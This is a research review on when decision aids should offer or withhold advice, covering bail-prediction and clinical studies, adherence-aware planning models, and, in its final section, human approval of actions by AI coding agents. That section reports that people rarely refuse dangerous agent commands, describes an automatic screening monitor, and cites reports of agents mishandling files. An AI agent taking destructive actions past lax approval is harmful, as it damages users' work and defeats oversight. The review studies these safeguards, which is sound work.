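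Noti and Chen looked for cleaner evidence within the random group, where everyone had the same screen. Participants who received less advice accepted a larger share of it, which the researchers call a scarcity effect. The correlation was −0.23, so the amount of advice explained about 5% of the variation in acceptance. Chance alone would keep the rate at which most participants received advice within about seven percentage points of the average, so the pattern may not hold for people who receive advice every time. The amount of advice was also not entirely random, because the system showed none when a participant's prediction matched the algorithm's. People who followed the advice may have learned to predict as the algorithm does, matched it more often and so received less advice. That would produce the same correlation even if scarcity had no effect.

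Constant advice did not seem to annoy people, as average enjoyment was between 3.8 and 3.9 out of 5 in every group. But it did change how they made predictions. The algorithm never predicted a risk of 0%, and people who always saw its estimates entered 0% in only 2% of their first predictions. People with the learned policy did so in 11%, about as often as people with no advice. Imitating the algorithm hurt accuracy here, because people who entered 0% were more accurate in those cases than on average.

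### Fewer false positives, more false negatives

The learned policy improved accuracy but also led to more missed violations. Noti and Chen treated any prediction above 30% as a judgment of high risk. Per 1,000 defendants, people with the learned policy wrongly labeled about 102 fewer as high-risk than people with constant advice did, but missed about 31 more who went on to break their terms. A court that considered a missed violation more than about 3.3 times as bad as a needless high-risk label would prefer constant advice. The false-positive rate fell for both Black defendants (from 45.6% to 31.9%) and white defendants (from 29.7% to 13.2%), but the gap between them did not narrow.

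The shift probably comes from how the researchers labeled the training data. Suppose a defendant's true risk is 30% and the algorithm estimates it correctly. A person who predicts 10% will be closer to the outcome than the algorithm seven times in ten, because seven in ten such defendants keep to the terms. The label will then usually be "do not advise", even though the person has underestimated the risk. If the person predicts 50%, the label will usually be "advise". A policy trained on these labels learns to correct people who predict too high and to leave alone many who predict too low. Comparing average squared errors over many similar defendants would avoid this bias.

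### Estimating who is more likely to be right

Noti and Chen's policy learned from the predictions of other people, so it treated everyone who gave the same answer alike. Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should I Trust*, tried to estimate each person's chance of being right about each case, which they call correctness likelihood. Participants used facts such as age, education and occupation to predict whether an American adult earned more than $50,000 a year.

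Participants first judged 20 people without help. The software turned their answers into if-then rules, which participants could edit to match how they thought they decided. For each new case, the software found the ten most similar people in its records, applied the participant's rules to them and calculated how often the rules gave the right answer, giving closer matches more weight. In a test with 30 people, the average estimate of a person's accuracy had a correlation of 0.48 with their actual accuracy. That is imperfect, but in a small separate study, people's own confidence had no significant relationship with their accuracy.

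The researchers then used three designs to compare the person's likelihood with the AI's. The first showed both numbers next to the recommendation. The second made people answer before seeing the recommendation whenever their own likelihood was higher. The third hid the recommendation in those cases but still showed which facts had influenced the AI.

| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 70.0% |
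| Person alone | 72.1% |
| Recommendation with the AI's confidence | 72.0% |
| Both likelihoods displayed | 75.8% |
| Order of work changed | 76.7% |
| Recommendation sometimes hidden | 75.4% |

Only changing the order significantly improved accuracy over showing the AI's confidence, by about one more correct answer in 20. The other two designs narrowly missed significance. Hiding the recommendation protected people from wrong advice but also withheld correct advice. When the person's estimated likelihood of being right was higher than the AI's but the AI was right, people did significantly worse with the recommendation hidden than with either of the other two designs.

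Displaying both likelihoods leaves users to decide how to use them. Of the 59 people who saw them, 19 said they followed whichever was higher, and 15 said they ignored them. Some doubted that software could estimate their ability, and a few lost confidence after seeing a low score.

### Adjusting to the user's trust

A system can also give its recommendation every time but vary the information it shows alongside. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, built a simulated assistant that adds reasons to believe its advice when the user trusts it too little and reasons to doubt it when the user trusts it too much. They tested it on laypeople answering science questions and on doctors diagnosing patients from written symptoms. For each of 30 problems, participants chose an answer, saw the AI's choice and its confidence, and made a final decision. They then learned the correct answer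 and rated their trust in the assistant from 0 to 10.

Before adding any reasons, the researchers checked whether trust affected decisions. They counted only cases in which the participant's first choice differed from the AI's. Doctors switched to 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

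In the three groups they studied, Srinivasan and Thomason found correlations of 0.80 to 0.95 between trust and the rate of switching to the AI's answer. Spillner and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.25 between trust and agreement with advice. The two results are compatible because Srinivasan and Thomason correlated the averages for each level of trust, which removes most of the variation between people and cases. Trust predicts the average response well, but it is a much weaker predictor of what one doctor will do with one diagnosis.

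The assistant responds to the user's last rating as follows:

| Trust rating | What accompanies the recommendation |
|---|---|
| Below 5 | A supporting explanation of three or four sentences |
| 5 to 8 | Only the AI's confidence |
| Above 8 | One or two reasons why the recommendation might be wrong |

When trust was low, supporting explanations reduced the rejection of correct advice by 13% to 31% and raised the accuracy of final decisions by 10% to 19%. When trust was high, counter-explanations reduced the acceptance of wrong advice by 10% to 23% and raised accuracy by 8% to 20%. These gains apply only to cases of initial disagreement at those levels of trust, and were smaller over all levels. Showing supporting explanations every time helped less, and made doctors' decisions less accurate than showing none.

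Making laypeople wait ten seconds before their final decision also reduced over-trust. A message that the AI was "thinking", when it was doing no extra work, did not reduce under-trust.

This method would be difficult to use on a hospital ward, because doctors seldom learn the right answer within seconds and few would rate their trust after every patient. When Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from the course of the interaction instead, their best model's estimates had a correlation of only 0.51 with the ratings. There were only about 20 doctors in each condition. The fixed cutoffs could also create under-trust by giving users reasons for doubt when their high trust is appropriate, as a rating of 9 may be for an assistant that is nearly always right.

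### What silence means

If a system gives advice only some of the time, people may take its silence as a sign that their own judgment is sound. That would have been reasonable in Noti and Chen's experiment. When the learned policy showed no advice, the person's prediction was at least as accurate as the algorithm's in 79% of cases, compared with 62% overall. But silence can also mean that the system has no reliable advice to give, in which case it is no reason for reassurance.

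Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested how professionals respond to this second kind of silence. They gave 259 American hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, based on real cases, and asked them to choose treatments. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, or any combination, and each condition had its own treatment. An AI model rated how likely each condition was.

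Every clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. Half of the clinicians saw every rating. For the other half, the system withheld all the wrong ratings and a few correct ones, and displayed a message that the model "defers to you". The researchers could withhold every wrong rating because they already knew the diagnoses, so they tested selective advice with an unusually good filter. The table covers only the conditions for which the system would withhold its rating.

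| | No AI | Ratings shown | Ratings withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments given (false positives) | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments missed (false negatives) | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding wrong ratings prevented the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed ones. Clinicians missed as many needed treatments when the model withheld its ratings as when it showed mostly wrong ones. They seem to have taken a missing rating as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, even though all of them had ticked a box to confirm that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". Alternatively, the conditions with visible ratings may have come to mind more easily.

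The patients without AI always came first, so tiredness may have contributed to the later misses. The effect also seemed smaller among clinicians who had used decision support before. Their rate of missed treatments rose by two percentage points, compared with 13 among the others. People may learn from experience what it means when a system gives no advice, but the experienced group was also older and included more physicians.

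Designers can show users that a tool has checked their work even when it has no advice to give. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) describes AI Consult, a tool that Penda Health uses in its Nairobi clinics. A language model reads the clinician's notes during each visit and returns one of three colors. Red opens a message that the clinician has to acknowledge, yellow shows a bell that the clinician can click or ignore, and green shows a tick. The tick means that the tool has checked the notes and found no concern, so clinicians don't have to wonder whether it is running. The tick could still encourage over-trust if clinicians treat it as proof that nothing is wrong.

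### Defending the decision to withhold advice

If a patient died of an untreated condition that the software had rated as likely, the hospital would find it hard to explain why the software had hidden that rating, even if hiding such ratings helped patients on average. In 13% of all predictions, Noti and Chen's policy hid an estimate that was more accurate than the person's. Always showing advice causes errors too, but the person who makes them has seen all the advice the system could give.

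Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge that selective explanations will not suit every setting. They point out that a company selling an assistant to doctors may worry more about over-trust than under-trust, because it could be liable when doctors follow bad advice. Such a company might withhold more than patients would want.

A system can avoid much of this difficulty by limiting its interruptions without hiding its advice. The most accurate design in Ma and colleagues' study always showed the recommendation, though sometimes only after the person had answered. AI Consult marks moderate concerns with a yellow bell, which clinicians can click to read the advice. However, people may miss useful advice if they always have to ask for it. An earlier version of AI Consult required clinicians to press a button for advice, and they used it in only about 60% of visits.

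### Judges and clinicians at work

Noti and Chen list as a limitation that their participants were not judges. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyzed a randomized trial with a judge in Dane County, Wisconsin. The judge decided whether to require cash bail and received recommendations from a risk assessment in a random half of cases. In the 1,891 cases analyzed, the judge agreed with the assessment 75.5% of the time after seeing it and 69.9% without it. The recommendations did not significantly improve the judge's decisions.

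The researchers then used the same data to estimate when it would be best to show the recommendation. The best policy was to withhold it in the vast majority of cases and show it only for defendants with many risk factors. This supports selective advice, but the estimated benefit was tiny. Compared with never showing the recommendation, the policy would lead to one fewer wrong decision per 100 cases, and nobody has tested it in court.

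The benefit was probably so small because the assessment could rarely improve on the judge's decisions. On its own, it was harsher than the judge and recommended more unnecessary bail. Noti and Chen's algorithm, by contrast, was much more accurate than their unaided participants. Choosing when to give advice cannot help much if the advice is seldom better than the decision the person would have made without it. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review, finds that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions, and that researchers still know little about how judges respond to them. *Triage Score* (2026) compares judges with and without the same kind of assessment in another randomized trial, in Utah.

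The evidence from clinics is more encouraging. Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without AI Consult. Independent physicians who reviewed the records found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The research team included staff of Penda Health and of OpenAI, which made the underlying model.

Penda had to adjust the tool a lot to get the alert rate right. In early tests, the tool gave a red alert whenever part of a patient's history was missing. These alerts were reasonable, but there were too many for clinicians to act on, so Penda made the threshold more lenient. It also found that acknowledging one alert could set off another before the clinician had finished writing. Even in the final version, 45% of visits had a red alert at first, which is high for a tool designed to interrupt only when necessary.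 The figure fell to 35% during the study, and Korom and colleagues think clinicians learned to avoid the mistakes that caused the alerts.

A randomized trial of AI Consult followed. NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) reports that the tool improved the quality of decisions but did not significantly change patients' short-term outcomes. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, the trial enrolled 9,691 patients, and treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of those in the AI group and 2.0% of the others. Failures were so rare that the trial could easily have missed a small benefit. Reviewers judged more than 90% of 1,000 high-severity alerts safe and appropriate. That is a far higher share than in the sepsis and drug-alert studies, although "appropriate" is an easier standard to meet than a confirmed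 diagnosis.

Both Nairobi studies compared AI Consult with no AI. They show that an assistant that limits its interruptions can improve clinicians' decisions, but not that it improves them more than one that interrupts every time. Penda could test this by turning the yellow bells into compulsory messages for half of its clinicians, then comparing the two groups' errors and how often each group acts on the red alerts.

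## A model in which every piece of advice has a cost

Noti and Chen's policy treated each defendant as a separate case, but in many jobs one decision affects the next. A driver who changes lanes now may need no warning ten seconds later. Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice*, worked out mathematically when a system should give advice over a whole sequence of decisions if each piece of advice has a cost. (They are not the team that tested the coding assistant with 5-second and 20-second waits.)

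### How the model works

The model is a Markov decision process, a standard way to describe a sequence of decisions. At each step the person is in some state, which contains everything relevant about the situation, such as the positions of nearby cars. The person takes an action, earns a reward and moves to a new state, which may depend partly on chance. The aim is to earn as much total reward as possible in a fixed number of steps.

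The person has a usual policy, which is the probability of taking each action in each state without help. The system isn't designed to change this policy. At each step, it either recommends one action or makes no recommendation, in which case the person follows the usual policy. If it recommends an action, the person takes it with a probability called the adherence level, *θ*, which can vary by state and action.

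The system tries to maximize the reward from the task minus a charge, *β* (beta), for each piece of advice:

Reward when the system gives advice = reward from the task − *β*

Reward when it stays silent = reward from the task

The penalty *β* for each piece of advice measures annoyance in the same units as task reward. If a correct decision earns one point and *β* is 0.1, ten pieces of advice cancel out one correct decision. Once the task and the person are known, the system can find the best policy by working backward from the last step. At each step, it adds each option's immediate reward to the best total available afterward and chooses the option with the highest sum.

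Chen and colleagues proved that the best policy gives advice only when advising now, and then continuing with the best possible advice, earns at least *β* more than staying silent to the end. Advice can meet this condition and still not be worth giving. For example, advice might raise a person's chance of being right by 2 percentage points on one decision and by 30 on a later, unrelated one. Advising on both earns 0.32 more than silence, so if *β* is 0.1, advice on the first decision meets the condition. But that advice adds only 0.02 and costs 0.1, so the best policy gives advice only on the second. At each moment, the system has to compare advising now with staying silent now, assuming the best continuation in both cases.

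### An example with one decision

With a single decision, the rule is simple. A right choice earns one point and a wrong choice earns nothing. The person chooses rightly with probability *q* when unaided and follows correct advice with probability *θ*. Silence then earns *q* on average and advice earns *θ* − *β*, so advice pays only if:

*θ* − *q* > *β*

Suppose *θ* is 0.8 and *β* is 0.1, so that advice is worth 0.7. The system should give advice to a person who is right half the time, because silence is worth only 0.5, but stay silent for a person who is right 90% of the time, because silence is then worth 0.9. The cutoff is at *q* = 0.7.

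The second case is odd because correct advice lowers the skilled person's chance of being right from 90% to 80%, even before the charge. This happens because the model defines adherence, *θ*, as the overall probability that the person takes the recommended action. A person who does not adhere must do something else, even if they would have chosen the recommended action without advice.

People rarely behave like this. A doctor who is about to order a blood culture is unlikely to cancel it because an alert recommends one. Chen and colleagues assume in one of their proofs that advice never makes a person less likely to take the recommended action, but the example with *q* = 0.9 and *θ* = 0.8 breaks that assumption.

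*The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) uses a more realistic definition, in which a person who ignores advice goes back to the usual policy and may still choose correctly. The chance of being right after correct advice is then *θ* + (1 − *θ*) × *q*, so the gain from advice is *θ* × (1 − *q*), which is never negative. The table compares the two definitions, again with *θ* = 0.8 and *β* = 0.1.

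| | Unaided: 50% right | Unaided: 90% right |
|---|---|---|
| Right after advice, Chen and colleagues | 80% | 80% |
| Net gain after the charge | +0.20 | −0.20 |
| Right after advice, Grand-Clément and Pauphilet | 90% | 98% |
| Net gain after the charge | +0.30 | −0.02 |

Under both definitions, the system should stay silent for the skilled person, but under the second this is only because an eight-point improvement does not justify the cost of advice. The choice matters more for people in between. Someone who is right 80% of the time would receive advice only under the second definition.

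The two models would agree if designers measured *θ* in Chen's sense separately for people of different skill, which would give 0.90 for the first person in the table and 0.98 for the second. A hospital that measured one average and applied it to everyone would withhold useful advice from its better staff. Adherence is also hard to measure because, as Grand-Clément and Pauphilet point out, nobody can tell whether a person followed advice that matched what they would have done anyway.

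Advice that is sometimes wrong can realistically make a skilled person perform worse. If advice is right with probability *c*, and people follow it equally often whether it is right or wrong, the second definition gives a gain of *θ* × (*c* − *q*). With advice that is right 85% of the time, the person who is right half the time gains 28 percentage points and the person who is right 90% of the time loses 4. Correct advice could also do harm by breaking someone's concentration, but designers can account for that in *β*.

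### Ranking moments by importance

Few people could say what *β* should be, so Chen and colleagues suggest solving the problem for many values. When *β* is near zero, the system gives advice wherever it helps at all. As *β* rises, the system drops less useful advice and keeps the advice for moments when the person most needs help. With *θ* = 0.8 and the first definition, the system would stop advising on separate decisions with *q* of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2 when *β* reached 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 respectively.

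The order is less tidy when decisions affect one another. For example, a navigation system might either recommend a better route at the start of a trip, which saves three minutes, or correct two later turns, which saves two minutes each but only if the driver did not take the better route. If each piece of advice costs half a minute, the two corrections are better, saving a net three minutes compared with two and a half. If each costs a minute and a half, the early recommendation is better, saving a net one and a half minutes compared with one. The system therefore gives the early recommendation only at the higher cost, so the importance of that recommendation depends on what other advice the system would give.

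The user can instead set a budget, such as no more than three pieces of advice per trip. Chen and colleagues show that this is closely related to the charge, because the right charge keeps the system within the budget. Most people would find a budget easier to choose than a value of *β*. However, the model limits only the average number per trip, so some trips could have five pieces of advice and others one.

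### Tests with simulated players

Noti and Chen tested their policy on people, but Chen and colleagues used only simulated players. Their main test was a version of the game Flappy Bird, in which a bird crosses a grid 20 cells long and seven high. The bird moves forward one cell at a time, and the player chooses whether it also goes up one cell, up two or down one. Each star it collects earns one point, and hitting a wall or the edge ends the game. The first part of the map has mostly stars, the second has mostly walls, and the third has both.

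One simulated player went for stars in the next column and the other avoided walls. Both followed advice 90% of the time, except advice to go up two cells, which they followed 70% of the time. With a charge of 0.3 points for each piece of advice, the system advised the star collector almost only in the second and third parts of the map, and the wall avoider mostly in the first and third. It generally gave no advice where the player's own habits worked well.

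The learning method also did better than a general-purpose algorithm when the system had information about the game and the player's habits but not the adherence level. The method starts by assuming that the player follows all advice, then lowers its estimate of adherence as evidence comes in. In a second test, a simulated driver could see one row of traffic ahead and the system could see two. The system again learned nearly the best policy, for penalties from 0.1 to 1 per piece of advice.

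These tests show that the method can solve the model, but not that the model describes how people behave. The driving test includes the unrealistic response to advice described above. When only the left lane is free, an unaided driver always moves into it, but the stated adherence level implies that a driver told to move left would do so only 70% of the time. The system could therefore sometimes be staying silent because advice would make the simulated driver worse.

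The system also needed far more practice than a person could provide. It trained on 800,000 games with the star collector and 200,000 with the wall avoider. At 30 seconds a game, a person would need more than 6,600 hours to play 800,000 games. On a simpler map with a budget of one piece of advice, the system needed only 1,500 games, or about 12 hours. A real system would have to learn mostly from records of other people, as Noti and Chen's did.

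### Why the best advice can differ from the best decision

So far the system has only had to choose when to recommend the right action. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show that the best action to recommend when people always follow advice can be the wrong one when they follow it only some of the time.

Their example has five abstract states, one of which they suggest could represent a new treatment. A doctor's usual treatment has a value of 0.50. The new treatment has a value of 0.55 if the doctor also follows unfamiliar advice at the next step, but −0.45 if the doctor goes back to old habits.

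If the doctor follows each recommendation 80% of the time, 64% of patients receive the new treatment properly, 16% start it and then receive the wrong follow-up, and 20% receive the usual treatment:

0.64 × 0.55 + 0.16 × (−0.45) + 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.38

This is worse than the 0.50 the doctor would have achieved without advice. The system should recommend the new treatment only if the doctor follows advice more than 95% of the time, and the usual treatment otherwise. (The paper gives a cutoff that works out at 90% here, but by its formula the new treatment would still do worse than the usual one at 92%.) Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that the loss from ignoring adherence can be arbitrarily large in problems like this, though only in examples built to produce such a loss.

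They also measured the loss in two simulations from earlier research. One concerned when to repair a machine that wears out. If the operator's habit was never to repair it, recommending the ideal plan did up to 13.3% worse than the best advice for that level of adherence. If the operator's habit was to repair the machine once it had broken, the largest loss was 4.0%.

The other simulation concerned drug doses for a patient whose health could decline. The largest loss was 6.5% if the doctor habitually prescribed a low dose, 1.0% for a medium dose and close to zero for a high dose. The ideal plan gives high doses to the sickest patients, so a doctor who ignores it and prescribes a low dose may do serious harm. A doctor who habitually prescribes a high dose already treats those patients as the plan recommends.

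Partial adherence does not change what to recommend if each decision is separate from the next, as with a series of unrelated patients. Designers of a system that draws a box around a possible polyp therefore have little reason to change its advice because doctors sometimes ignore it. They have more reason to do so if the system recommends the first step of a long treatment, because later decisions depend on that step. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show that when designers know only that adherence lies within some range, planning for the lowest value in the range gives the best guaranteed result.

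Some evidence from real work supports adjusting advice to what people will do. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite a study of warehouses run by the Chinese company Alibaba, where an algorithm recommended box sizes to packers. It didn't account for items that fold or compress, and packers often chose a different box. The researchers changed the recommendations for orders where they expected the packer to overrule the algorithm more than half the time. Packers then departed from the recommendations 19.3% less often, and packing time fell by 4.5%. Part of the gain may have come from better recommendations rather than from accounting for adherence.

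### When adherence changes

Both models assume that adherence does not depend on how much advice the person has already received, whereas in the clinics Ancker and colleagues studied, acceptance was 30% lower for each additional reminder per encounter. The models also leave out the trust a person gains from seeing good advice.

The cost *β* can represent fatigue. Suppose that each piece of advice makes a person one percentage point less likely to follow each of the next 20, and that following a piece of advice is worth 0.5 points. Giving advice now then loses 20 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.1 points later, which equals *β* in the example above. But this loss should shrink toward the end of a shift, when less advice is still to come, while a fixed *β* stays the same.

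In *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022) vary the penalty for sending a message. Their phone app, Oralytics, decides twice a day whether to send a message encouraging the user to brush their teeth. The reward is the number of seconds of good brushing, up to 180, minus a penalty that applies only if the app has sent many messages in the past week. For people who already brush well, the penalty starts when they have received messages on roughly half of recent occasions. A further penalty applies to everyone when they have received messages on roughly 80% of them.

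Trella and colleagues describe this charge as a crude substitute for calculating how a message affects later ones. A full calculation would need more data than they expected from about 72 people over 70 days. Experts chose the cutoffs, and the researchers set the size of the charge by testing values in a simulation. The brushing records behind the simulation came from people who had received no messages, so the records contained no information about how messages annoy people.

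The team then used Oralytics in a clinical trial, which Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe in *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial*. According to *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (2024), the trial had 79 participants, all of whom received the messages. Without a comparison group, the trial cannot show whether the penalty for sending messages made the app more useful. The team planned a randomized trial for 2025.

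In other models, trust changes over time. In *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024), trust changes after each recommendation according to how well the robot performed, and the chance that the person accepts the next one is proportional to trust. *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (2020) adds workload, and estimates both trust and workload from the person's decisions.

*Personalized and Trust-Aware Health Recommendation Policies for a Construction Workplace* (Mollabagher, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) models a system that recommends rest breaks to construction workers. The system chooses how far a worker's health must decline before it can recommend a break (the display threshold) and how often to recommend one beyond that point. The probability that the worker takes a recommended break equals the worker's trust, a number between 0 and 1. Trust rises if the system recommends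 a break and the worker's health is poor afterward, or if it doesn't recommend one and the worker's health is fine. It falls in the other two cases.

This captures the damage from both false alarms and misses but, oddly, it can also lower trust when the advice works. If a worker's health is 25% below normal and the worker counts a decline of 20% or more as poor, taking the break in the simulation reduces the decline to 17.5%, so trust falls. Ignoring the advice increases the decline to 30%, so trust rises. Some workers may conclude that they never needed the break, but others would notice that they felt better after it.

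Mollabagher and colleagues compared a policy that plans two steps ahead with one that learned to plan much further ahead. For some workers, the two-step policy gave no advice at first because the lost working time outweighed the immediate health benefit. Without advice, these workers' health declined and they lost trust in the system, which then had to start giving advice late. The long-term policy recommended breaks from the start. In one of the two cases shown in detail, this led to lower trust and worse health at first but better results later. The two-step policy was still competitive overall and sometimes did better.

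If real workers respond like this, a fixed penalty for each piece of advice could make a new system advise too rarely, because it would discourage early advice, which has extra value in building trust. But this result comes entirely from simulation, and the model includes no direct penalty for annoyance. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet warn that a wrong assumption about how adherence changes could lead to bad advice, and they suspect that planning for these changes would be intractable in complex problems.

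### How to measure annoyance

Researchers who choose the penalty for each piece of advice can get whatever result they expect. *Adaptive Interventions with User-Defined Goals for Health Behavior Change* (2023) reports a simulation in which always sending notifications made people walk more but lowered the total reward, because the reward included a penalty for too many notifications. With a small enough penalty, always sending them could have given a higher total reward than the alternatives. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) recommends that researchers openly report limits on burden as part of the policy.

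One way to measure annoyance is to ask people how much they would pay to avoid an interruption. If a programmer would pay $1 when concentrating and 10 cents otherwise, and is concentrating 30% of the time, an interruption at a random moment costs an average of 0.3 × $1 + 0.7 × $0.10 = 37 cents. If a correct decision is worth $5, *β* is about 0.07. These answers are easy to collect, but people may not know what an interruption costs them.

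Goldstein, McAfee and Suri, in *The Cost of Annoying Ads*, measured annoyance from behavior instead. They paid people per email sorted and let them quit at any time. They randomly assigned people to see annoying ads, harmless ads or none, and varied the pay. People sorted more emails when the pay was higher and fewer when the ads were annoying, so the researchers could calculate how much extra pay would make up for the annoying ads. Decision Science News puts it at more than a dollar per thousand ads, which is more than websites typically earned for showing them.

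A dollar per thousand is a tenth of a cent per ad. An alert that takes up ten seconds of work would cost far more, about 17 cents for someone paid $60 an hour. Researchers could run a similar experiment with advice by randomly varying how often people receive it and how much they earn. They would have to separate the annoyance from the benefit of the advice, perhaps by giving some people extra, useless alerts. Quitting would be a poor measure on a hospital ward, because nurses can't leave a shift when alerts annoy them. They are more likely to stop reading the alerts, so the experiment would also have to track how often they respond to the ones that matter.

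## Approval requests from AI agents

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task by itself, for example by editing files and running commands on a person's computer. Some of these actions could delete work or expose private data, so many agents ask for approval first. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, originally needed approval for most changes and commands. A long task can involve dozens or sometimes hundreds of requests.

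Each approval request from an AI agent is a recommendation to say yes, and the agent waits for an answer. A doctor who clicks past a drug alert without reading it and a programmer who does the same with an approval request are both doing whatever lets the work continue. But the doctor's click rejects the advice while the programmer's accepts it, so the same habit leads to disuse in a clinic and to automation bias with AI agents when the proposed action is harmful.

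### What a high approval rate can mean

Anthropic reported in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that users approved 93% of requests. A later post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), put the figure at 97%. Neither figure shows whether people read the requests. If 20 out of 1,000 requests should be refused, a programmer who reads them all and refuses those 20 has an approval rate of 98%, while one who refuses 30 at random without reading them has a rate of 97%.

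| | Reads the requests | Clicks without reading |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 18 of 20 | About 1 of 20 |
| Acceptable requests refused | 12 of 980 | About 29 of 980 |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |

A change in the approval rate is just as ambiguous. If the agent improves until only two requests in 1,000 are harmful, the careful programmer's approval rate rises to almost 99%. The rise from 93% to 97% could mean that the agent made better proposals, that users read them less, or that the mix of users changed.

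Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. The share of reviews that ended in approval rose from 30.1% in the first half of each reviewer's record to 36.8% in the second. Reviewers also wrote fewer comments, which Yu and colleagues take as a sign of habituation. But better code would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments, because reviewers mostly comment when they find something wrong. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, which rules out a general increase in leniency but not an improvement in the agents. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of code quality.

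### Planting a dangerous request

The table suggests that a better test is to include requests known to be bad and count how many people refuse them. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers working on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's automatic screening system, auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

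The testers would not have helped much as a second check either. They refused only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, or about 5%, compared with about 15% of the commands it blocked. This suggests that people and software tended to miss the same commands, although six refusals is a small number to base this on.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This looks like automation complacency, though testers who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest all along. Claude Code's ordinary users refuse 3% of all requests, so a 5% refusal rate for dangerous ones may be little better than chance. Anthropic did not report how many safe requests the testers refused, which we would need to know to confirm this.

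The testers had no files of their own to lose, and programmers working on their own projects would probably be more careful. Anthropic was also arguing for its own product. The exact 13.6% figure may not apply elsewhere, but it would have to be wrong by a very large factor for manual approval to match the screening system on these commands.

Reading time is another possible measure. It can identify approvals made too quickly for the person to have read the command, such as half a second for a long one, but a person who takes a minute may still not have understood it. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants checked work done by AI agents. They ran tests and inspected the output, but often did not do the check that would have exposed the defect. Their confidence was about the same across tasks, even though the share of defects they found varied a lot. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant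 Oversight* (2026) found that people who read a detailed record of an agent's steps missed small but important errors.

Part of the problem is that a request usually shows the command but not its effects, and a short command can start a long program that the person has never seen. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Uninformative requests contributed to 31 of them. In 80 of the reports, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid answering so many requests.

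### What programmers say they do

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, surveyed software practitioners about approval requests. Of the 107 who answered these questions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

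However, about 77% of respondents said they checked more carefully when an agent asked to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% said they did so when a request was unexpected. If they do as they say, they adjust their attention to the risk at least somewhat, unlike the Alabama prescribers, who overrode alerts for life-threatening allergies as often as any others.

A second survey gives reason to doubt this. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers how often they approved seven types of action without close review. 21% said they often did so even for reading passwords and other sensitive files. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. This difference could easily be due to chance.

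Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much people used agents. Learning about incidents probably does not make people careless, and those who had heard of them may differ in other ways. But the result gives little reason to think that warnings alone would solve the problem.

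### From approving each step to stepping in

Many experienced users stop approving individual actions. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic analyzed records of Claude Code use. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among those with 750 sessions, this rose to more than 40%. The more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the work the agent does before it next stops.)

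Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but by watching and intervening instead of approving each step. This is plausible, but the interruptions could have other explanations. Users who approve each step have less need to interrupt because they can refuse an action before it happens, and experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more correction. The users who reach 750 sessions may also have been more willing to trust the agent from the start.

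The interruptions were mostly about getting the work right. The most common reason, in 32% of cases, was to supply missing technical information or a correction. The next, in 17%, was that the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues gave similar reasons. About 65% said they stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

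Intervention works well for a misunderstanding that develops over several minutes but badly for a deletion that takes less than a second, because the person has to be watching and react in time. Wu and colleagues also found no sign that developers who gave agents more freedom made up for it elsewhere. These developers approved actions without close review more often and did not use more safeguards.

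In a sample of almost a million actions by agents built on Anthropic's models, only 0.8% appeared irreversible (sending an email to a customer, for example). If an agent asked for approval only for those, a task with 500 actions would lead to about four requests. However, a language model made this estimate by classifying each action from limited context, and an agent would have to recognize irreversible actions before taking them.

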